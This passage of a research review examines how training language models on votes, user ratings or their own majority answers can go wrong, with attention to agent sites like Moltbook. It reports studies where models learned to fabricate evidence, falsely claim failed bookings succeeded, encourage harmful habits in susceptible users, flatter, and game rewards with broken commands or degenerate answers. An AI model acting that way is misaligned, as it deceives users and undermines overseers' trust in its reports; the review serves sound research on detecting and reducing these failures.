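The most direct way to remove the ranking's influence is to choose at random what people see. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which users rated posts in several different orders. Random order produced the least biased ratings, while ordering by popularity made the results highly inconsistent. But a random feed can contain many uninteresting posts, which reduces engagement.

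A platform can limit this drawback by filling only a few places in each feed at random, as long as every post still gets enough views. For a post that 5% of readers would upvote, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 random views. Exploration can also speed up degeneration if the ranking learns from it. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender had this effect because it uncovered items that reinforced interest more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration down again.

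Correction for position changes how much each reaction counts, without changing the feed. In the example with two equally good posts, the lower position gave its post 62.5% of the top post's chance of a click. Dividing by 0.625 turns its 100 clicks into 160, the same as the top post. The developer has to know the effect of position, which usually takes some randomized data to measure. Small chances also produce large weights, so one accidental click at a position with 1% of the top position's chance counts as 100. The correction can't help a post that nobody saw, because that post has no clicks to weight.

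In a test they described as preliminary, Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation with repeated training and found that it could increase enjoyment while reducing homogenization. Weighting for position does not correct for herding, because a vote that merely follows an earlier vote still counts in full. A site could reduce herding by hiding scores until after people vote, but readers would lose a quick way to find good posts.

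A recommender shows people items it predicts they will like, so a high rating may reflect the choice of audience as well as the item. Krauth and colleagues use causal inference to estimate how users would respond to a recommendation if the system's predictions had not influenced who received it. Their method adjusts for those predictions. Roughly speaking, it compares users who had the same predicted interest in an item but received different recommendations.

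Developers can use the method with any recommender trained to minimize a loss, and they don't have to show users worse posts. But they have to keep a record of past predictions, and there must be some differences in what similar users saw. If the system recommended a post to everyone above a certain predicted interest and to nobody below it, there would be no suitable users to compare. Anything else that affected both what users saw and how they rated it, such as a coordinated campaign, could still bias the result.

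### What carries over to agent sites

The bias from visibility doesn't depend on human psychology, because an agent that fetches only the top 25 posts can't vote on the 26th, whatever model it runs on. Moltbook uses votes to rank posts, so an early lead can bring a post more readers and therefore more votes.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the Music Lab experiment with language-model agents and concludes that they, like people, are prone to herding. Each world had 720 agents, and the baseline was an independent group twice that size. The researchers compared worlds that ran on the same model to measure unpredictability, and checked how closely later recommendations followed those of the first 30 agents. They did not retrain the agents, so the results are about herding among fixed models.

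Agents can also agree without seeing one another's choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers. The models start with the same expectations, so their choices align from the beginning. Hiding scores would not prevent this kind of agreement. Because of this shared starting point, 30 upvotes from copies of one model are weaker evidence of quality than 30 upvotes from people who formed their opinions independently.

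Random exposure should be easier with agents than with people, because agents don't leave when a feed is dull. Moltbook averaged about 32,500 posts a day in its first 40 days, so giving each post 475 random views would take about 15 million views a day. If its roughly 185,000 active agents all visited every half hour, each would need to read fewer than two random posts per visit. Only the operator could arrange this on the live site, but any developer could do it in a private copy by paying for the computing.

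The bigger difference is where the voters' tastes come from. The teenagers in Music Lab had listened to music for years before the experiment, and seeing download counts for 48 unknown songs did not erase that experience. Their independent choices were therefore a fairly steady standard for judging the effects of popularity. Human tastes can change too, as the experiment on X suggests, but a platform can't replace them quickly.

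A developer who retrains the agents on an agent site could change their tastes. Suppose 10% of agents upvote a confident post under random exposure, and 14% do so after retraining. The higher figure may accurately measure what the retrained agents prefer, with no bias from ranking, even though the posts are no better. All three corrections estimate how the current voters would react under fairer exposure, not whether they have become worse judges. If their tastes changed, Chaney and colleagues' assumption of fixed tastes would no longer hold, and reinforced interest, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues, would become more plausible.

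A steady supply of new posts would protect less than the growing pool does in that model, because many of the new posts could repeat the style that earlier rounds rewarded.

With agents, a developer can keep an exact copy of the original voters, which is impossible with people. It could show the same random sample of posts to the original and retrained models, with scores hidden, and compare their votes. If only the retrained model preferred confident posts, retraining would be the likely cause. This comparison could show that voting had changed but not whether it had improved, since the original model might already have favored bad posts.

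## Training experiments: rewarding an audience's approval

In simpler experiments with unchanging voters, several research groups have trained a model to win the voters' approval, then measured what else changed in the model's writing. In most of these experiments, a language model played the voters, as it would on an agent site.

### One round of training on votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three writing tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

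For each training item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 voters with different short biographies, who each read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. In some runs, the researchers used rejection fine-tuning, which here meant training the model on the version most voters preferred. In others, they added text feedback, which also trained the model to predict what each voter had written. On an agent site, rejection fine-tuning would be like learning from votes, and adding text feedback would be like learning from comments as well.

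The researchers then had voters compare each trained model's texts with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They also asked a larger model, GPT-4o, whether each text had a particular flaw. For example, they counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78. The table shows the results for text feedback, with the share of flawed texts before and after training.

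| Task | Flaw | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's flawed texts | Llama's win rate | Llama's flawed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
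| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Flaws became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. In the other two, one for each method, Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented numbers after training and still won more votes.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The number of posts with an invented figure rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large an increase to be chance. But even if every extra invented figure had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these posts would account for only 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style, so a developer could probably remove the invented figures and keep much of the gain.

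Some of the other increases are too small to mean much, such as the rise from about 16 to 19 in Qwen's posts that encouraged unsafe acts. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o judge three times on each set of texts, which shows how consistent the judge was but not whether a second training run would give the same result. They also compared the judge's labels with human labels on 20 examples per flaw. The labels mostly matched, but the judge missed four of the ten texts that people had marked as encouraging unsafe acts.

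The results also depended on how the researchers described the voters. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence), the trained models won at least about as often as before, but flaws increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose in every case, while the other flaws rose in some and fell in others. On an agent site, owners write the files that describe their agents' characters, so the same training could have different side effects in different communities.

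### Whether the gains carry over to people

El and Zou tested one trained model on people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch written by the original Llama and the other by the version trained with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), and the simulated voters had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 25, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

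This test shows that approval from a simulated audience can carry over to people, but it is weak evidence that people reward false claims. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so a set of 49 would contain about one such pitch.

The writer and the voters were different models in these tests. In an extra experiment, the researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini, the model that played the voters, as the writer, while the voters kept their original weights. With rejection fine-tuning, its win rate reached 58.1% for sales but only 51.7% for social media posts. A model therefore doesn't automatically write what a copy of itself prefers. The paper gives no flaw rates for this case, which is the closest to a private agent site.

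### Longer training and a harder audience

El and Zou trained on each item only once and found fairly modest effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps of reinforcement learning and found much larger effects. They built a game from 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey court. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror and gave a probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The reward was mainly the change in that probability.

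With a stubborn juror, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised the probability from 10% to 59% on average, and the trained version raised it to 96%. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, fabrication appeared in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%. It also increased in two games not used in training, one about selling a house and the other about giving nutrition advice.

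To find the reason, Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. The tactics most strongly associated with success included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressuring the juror to change its mind, but also some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favor whichever successful tactics were easiest for the model to find.

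In a separate step, Qwen3.5, which had been easily persuaded as a juror, checked the speeches against a list of tactics and flagged and counted the fabrications. Even for a single model, then, approval of a text and a judgment of its accuracy when asked to check are different measurements. Upvotes on an agent site are closer to the juror's reaction.

The researchers found that instructions about acceptable tactics and prior training on honest examples reduced the problem at first, but the effect faded as reinforcement learning continued. A penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic worked better. After 200 steps, it had cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. The best compromise combined the penalty with instructions and honest examples from a stronger model.

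This penalty was practical because every trial came with a complete list of evidence, which a post on an agent site lacks.

### Finding the users who reward bad behavior

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with fixed weights played most of the users.

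In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had worked. In another, users talked about harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage those habits in users who rewarded it for doing so.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give it to those users while treating the other 98% properly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users reward encouragement of harmful habits and the rest punish it. A model that encouraged everyone would lose far more approval than it gained, but one that can tell users apart can encourage only the 200 and lose no approval from the other 9,800. The group's small size only reduces the number of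 examples the model can learn from.

This strategy suits public posts on an agent site less well, because everyone sees the same text. But many comments reply to one agent, whose name and earlier posts are visible. If some agents upvote every reply that agrees with them, training on votes could teach a model to agree with those agents and argue with the rest.

Standard defenses were unreliable. Adding safety training data, even as 75% of the mix, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to flag. General tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the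 same as the original.

The 2024 experiment used simulated users designed to reward bad behavior, so it can't show how many real users would reward it. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Newer results from Wei and colleagues support the broader finding that rewarding a simulated person's reaction can increase deception, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether models target susceptible individuals.

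Williams and colleagues tried rewarding models over conversations of up to ten turns, but found that training was too unstable to produce more harm than they saw with one or two. They expected better training methods to change this. The result is therefore only weakly reassuring about the kind of long-horizon environment Clark imagined.

### Chasing engagement without training

A model can also adapt to its audience without any change to its weights, by reading how earlier attempts did. Pan and colleagues (2024) named the harmful version of this in-context reward hacking. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same tweet topics and asked models to improve a tweet's engagement over several rounds. They scored each version's toxicity with software and counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise.

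Toxicity rose in 55% of runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. If it changed at random, it would rise in about half. These figures count any increase, even a mild tweet becoming slightly more toxic, so they don't measure how much toxicity rose. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Wan and colleagues reduced the effect without training. They had the model list three to five safety rules for the task before starting, then generate several candidates, combine or revise them, and choose one that was both safe and effective. This lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity to 37% for GPT-4 and 53% for Llama.

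*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents' later posts on Moltbook did not generally become more like their own earlier successful posts. One likely reason this differs from Wan and colleagues' result is that they explicitly told their models to increase engagement, which perhaps few owners of Moltbook agents do. An owner who wanted a popular agent could add that instruction to its files in one line, and removing votes from a developer's training data would not prevent this.

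### Approval from real users

In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, the reward sometimes penalized correct answers. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse, so their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals a low score. Filtering these cases out of its training data barely helped, so they balanced the heart reward with a separate safety reward.

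In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a made-up example of how that can happen, the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The developer multiplies the thumbs reward by a weight and adds it to the primary reward. Once the weight exceeds 0.75, the flattering answer has the higher total, so training favors flattery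 even though the primary reward still scores the honest answer higher.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment and also listed changes to memory and newer training data as possible contributors. It has not published a test that isolates the thumbs reward, so the case is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to flattery, but not of how much they did here. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

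Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, which can't show that a model has become too good at earning them. A developer using an agent site would have the same problem if it judged a new agent by votes from the same kind of agents that had supplied the reward.

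Training on user feedback can also work well over many rounds. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

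Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. The training system at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and corrected the reward.

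This is a company's account of its own product, and it covers only the problems the company found. Still, the feedback has an advantage that votes on an agent site usually lack, because programmers need the code to work and often find out within an hour whether it does. Each new version also has to pass a fixed set of tests before release, so user reactions are not the only measure of success.

### Polite users and bad lessons

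In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) put small models through up to a year of nightly training on their own work. In the main tests, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online store. A judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Fixed test tasks measured its progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

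When the judge used the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed near that level, even in the one run that lasted a year. When the model judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, the score in the year-long runs peaked at 52 around day six, returned to its starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small model that read only the user's request and reaction and never changed during a run. It resembles the judge in OpenClaw-RL, which turns replies into rewards. The first version did fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. The second version had trouble with realistic users, because people often thank an assistant that has failed. When one request produced no purchase, the user said that was perfectly fine, thanked the model for trying and left, and the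 judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the model was trained on one to three such attempts on the first night, and its scores fell to nearly zero and never recovered.

A third version ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict on the result. The judge then mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause of the decline is unknown, but bad lessons alone are unlikely to explain it, since at most a tenth of the runs' lessons came from failed attempts.

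A judge that reads users' reactions perfectly still can't learn from them what the users don't know. Kongsilp showed this with a customer service test in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the right booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. After 30 days of this training, a model with 1.7 billion weights solved 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also reduced its score, to 13%, so the failed conversations probably caused only part of the drop.

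Most voters on an agent site are in a similar position to these customers because they usually can't see whether a posted fix worked, and better software for interpreting their comments would not change that.

The store results may exaggerate how fragile larger systems are. The model mainly learned to finish a purchase, which it had rarely done before training, and when it collapsed, it stopped buying. With so few lessons on the first night, a single bad one could have a large effect. A developer with millions of votes would not depend on one comment, but a consistent bias toward polite or confident failures would still affect every batch.

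### When the voters change too

None of these experiments trained the audience along with the model. Kongsilp ran many rounds, as did Williams and colleagues, but their simulated users kept the same weights throughout. Cursor's users are people, who may change their habits but are not copies of Composer. On a closed agent site, copies of the model that had just learned to win votes would cast the next round of votes.

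One result from the courtroom game suggests that this could make the audience easier to fool. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the model at each stage whether they were true. Later versions of the model accepted more of the claims in each set, so the model had become worse at recognizing fabrications while it was learning to persuade. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognize, so the model was also producing cruder ones.

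Suppose an honest post gets votes from 35 of 100 agents, while a post with a made-up result gets votes only from the 30 who believe it. Training on votes then favors honesty. If retraining raises the number of believers to 40 and the honest post still gets 35 votes, the next round of training favors fabrication. An experiment with fixed voters would never show this reversal. The scenario is inferred from how the models answered true-or-false questions, which may not match how they would vote.

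Wei and colleagues trained the model to identify fabricated claims. It learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. The juror was a separate model that had not received this training, so fabrication still helped win its vote. If the writers and voters shared weights, the training would also make the voters more skeptical, and fabrication might stop earning votes.

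A fairly small experiment could test which effect is stronger. A developer could run El and Zou's social media task for ten rounds in two versions, one that keeps the original voters and one that gives the voters the writer's new weights after every round. Counting the invented numbers in each version would show whether changing the audience makes the problem worse. All of El and Zou's reported training and testing took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor, with an added cost for using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

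## Training experiments: rewarding answers that models check themselves

Clark's second filter selects solved problems, so it depends on whether an answer is right rather than whether voters like it. This makes the reward safer only if the check is independent of the models being trained. The table lists common checks from most to least independent.

| Check | What decides the result | How a wrong answer can pass |
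|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the original problem |
| Hidden tests | Running the program on inputs the model can't see | The tests miss the inputs on which it fails |
| Visible tests | Running the program on inputs the model can see | The program handles only those inputs |
| A different model's judgment | A model with other weights | Both models have learned the same mistake |
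| Majority vote among copies | The trained model's most common answer | That answer is wrong |
| The author's own confidence | The probability the model gives its own text | The model is sure of a wrong answer |

This ranking reflects how far training can shift each verdict rather than how accurate the verdict is, since a strong model's judgment can be more reliable than a carelessly written test. Proof checkers and tests are outside the model being trained, while a vote among its copies and its confidence in its own answer change with every update. A different model's judgment stays fixed only while that model's weights do. On a closed agent site, the judges would be retrained too, so their judgment would be little more independent than a vote among copies.

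### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote as a reward in *TTRL*. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, and a program took the most common final answer as the label. They trained the model on half of the solutions, giving each a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

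Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. On one mathematics benchmark, it did nearly as well as a model trained with the true answers.

A small example shows when agreement can stand in for correctness. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each right with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three are right is:

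10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each of five attempts is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time, and in the other 68% of cases the reward goes to the wrong answer. With 101 attempts, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each attempt is right with probability 0.6. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, when there are two possible answers, extra attempts make the vote more stable but can't correct a model that usually gets the question wrong. They also warn that a large majority for a wrong answer looks very reliable.

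Training then amplifies the majority answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed that each round multiplies the odds of that answer by at most a fixed factor, much as selection by votes multiplied the odds of confident posts. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round and the majority answer stays the same, five rounds raise accuracy from 60% to 92% on a question where that answer is right, and lower it from 40% to 8% on one where it is wrong.

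This explains how accuracy can rise without any outside information. Suppose a model gets 70 questions right 60% of the time and another 30 right 40% of the time, for an average accuracy of 54%. After long training on its own majority answers, it always gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so its average rises to 70%. A developer who watched only the average would see a 16-point gain and miss that the model no longer gets any of the 30 right. He et al. saw this pattern when they trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong.

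Real questions are more connected than those in this example, and training on one can help with another. In one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, a model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. They trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and it still improved on other problems. This may be partly because early training teaches a model to present its answers in the expected format, which helps on every question.

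It also helps when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This is because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority answer either, so they correctly received a reward of 0. The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because whenever the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

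### Shared mistakes

The five attempts in the earlier example were independent. Suppose instead that on half of all questions, five agents rely on the same source, such as a popular post, and all give the same answer. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right 64% of the time instead of 68%. The reliability of unanimous answers drops much more, from 88% with independent agents to 62% with the shared source, which is barely better than asking one agent.

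Models do share mistakes, even without reading one another's posts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time, but the models agreed more often than that. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using better models would not necessarily make the votes more independent.

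A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model taking part in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the other models often outvoted it.

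Stricter agreement rules still let some wrong labels through. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos and gets the labels by running a program, so majority votes could be checked against those labels. Across 7,420 groups of eight attempts, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong label for 52.5% of the groups. In 14.8%, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong option, so a filter that accepted only unanimous answers would have kept them.

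### From agreement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training on majority answers continues for longer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per problem and compared the results with training on true answers. On two of three problem collections, the two methods reached similar peak accuracy. On the hardest, DAPO, which has about 17,400 competition problems, self-training kept pace at first and peaked after 400–600 steps. The self-trained model's accuracy on other tests then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

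The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Always answering 1 earns the maximum reward because the reward is based on agreement between copies of the model.

The researchers found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could find with true answers to 1% of the problems. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems for the model, which they could pick out without true answers by measuring how strongly the original model's attempts agreed with each other.

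Their third remedy is the most relevant to a closed loop. The original model voted once on each problem, and the researchers used the stored results as labels throughout training. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Unlike the experiments on persuasion and user approval, this one compared fixed voters with retrained ones, and retraining the voters contributed to the failure. The experiment covered only mathematics problems with short answers. A developer with a private agent site could also keep the original voters, but their mistakes would stay in the reward permanently.

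He and colleagues found the same pattern with rewards for confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with a majority-vote reward and four measures of the model's confidence in its own text. Performance rose and then fell under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

How a model failed depended on the reward. One reward was the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If every word has a probability of 90%, a 10-word answer scores 0.35 and a 20-word answer scores 0.12. This favors short answers, and the model's answers became too short. Two other rewards were based on the average uncertainty over the whole text, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

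Results also depend on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding the majority answer produced lasting gains only for models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps.

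Training on a small, fixed set of problems does not always lead to collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, collapse did not occur over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon gives consistent answers to all of them and has little left to learn from the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing a model toward giving the same answer to every problem. Agent sites resemble this riskier case because they produce new posts every day.

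Models can check their own answers more successfully when checking is much easier than solving. One experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited weaknesses in its own checking, but they recovered while the number of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. These results are encouraging only for problems that are as easy to check as arithmetic.

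### Models judging their relatives

A developer could avoid relying on copies of the same model by asking a different model to judge whether a post solved its problem. But the judge may favor text from models like itself. This bias is hard to measure, because a Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be picking the better ones.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. The study used four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and collected 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers. No judge evaluated its own text. Even so, all four families' answers received more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Adding human judgments of quality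 to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

Judges may favor answers from related models partly because those answers are more familiar. On average, judges assigned each word in these answers about twice the probability they assigned to words in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, but that doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since a judge may find an answer predictable and favor it for the same underlying reason.

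Other studies give mixed evidence on whether judges favor their own model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, but a Qwen judge was harsher on its own. Sensitivity to answer order is a bigger problem with such judges. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

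On a site where a few model families write and vote, even a small preference could matter. Suppose 80% of 1,000 voters run on family A and the rest on family B, and they compare two equally good posts, one from each family. With Awuni and colleagues' average own-family preference of 6.7 points, each voter picks its own family's post about 53.4% of the time, so A's post gets about 52% of the votes. If the votes are otherwise independent, A's post wins about 89% of the time. A reward model trained only on which post won would therefore get data showing a much stronger preference for family A than the votes themselves show.

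Developers could limit this by giving each model family equal weight in the vote, but that would not help a post whose correct solution was unfamiliar to all of them.

### Passing a check without solving the problem

External checks avoid these biases, and they don't have to be perfect. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in their training data with the model's most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% did little harm in most settings, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. These wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, so training couldn't add to them, as it can when the labels are majority votes from the model being trained.

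A check can be independent and still test too little. Suppose someone posts a request for a sorting program and includes three example lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists passes the visible tests without being able to sort anything. Other agents may copy the trick once they see it accepted. Hidden tests would probably catch this program but could miss a subtler failure. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests and a less than 1% chance of passing 100.

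A correct final answer may not show that a model can solve similar problems. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the true ones. A Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. But Llama improved by only 10.8 points on new problems, while Qwen improved by 29.7. Another language model judged that much of the reasoning in Llama's correct solutions did not support the answer. On an agent site, a post with a correct answer and reasoning like this would earn the full reward under the same check, while teaching its readers a method that doesn't work.

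Rewarding solved problems also changes which problems agents post. Suppose an agent can post a routine script that passes its test 90% of the time or work on an unexplained bug that it fixes 20% of the time. If each pass earns a reward of 1, the script earns 0.9 on average and the bug 0.2. Training would favor routine scripts even if fixing the bug were far more useful. The site's share of solved problems would then rise because the problems had become easier.

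A developer could reward difficulty instead, but would need a way to measure it. He et al. describe R-Zero, which rewards one model for writing problems on which another model is about 50% confident. But answers can also split evenly because a question is ambiguous. Majority labels also become less reliable as problems get harder. In *AERO* (2026), a model wrote increasingly hard problems for itself, and by the fifth round the majority answer was right only 35% of the time. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), however, reports that labels became more accurate over three rounds when training started with easy problems and gradually moved to harder ones.

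*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer can gain votes from round to round. Its method combines voting with external tools that verify solutions, so that the false answer can lose the vote.

### Rewarding claims that readers can check

Many useful posts can't be tested as a whole but contain facts that someone could check. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) tested a reward for such facts in simulated AI search, where a language model answers questions and cites web pages. Writers rewrite their pages to attract citations. When the search engine's only defense was a warning to its model about manipulation, writers filled their pages with unsupported claims over five rounds of rewriting, and answers got worse.

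The researchers' alternative gives each rewritten page a suspicion score, based on how much it changed and how closely it matches known manipulation patterns. It then subtracts a credit:

credit = strength · min(cap, credit per fact · number of supported facts)

A fact counts if the original page supports it and the rewrite makes it easier to find. For a page about earbuds, the battery life, weight and sweat resistance would count, but "expert-recommended" would not unless the original supported it. A cap limits how much a writer can gain by adding facts. Pages with lower final scores appear earlier in the material the model reads.

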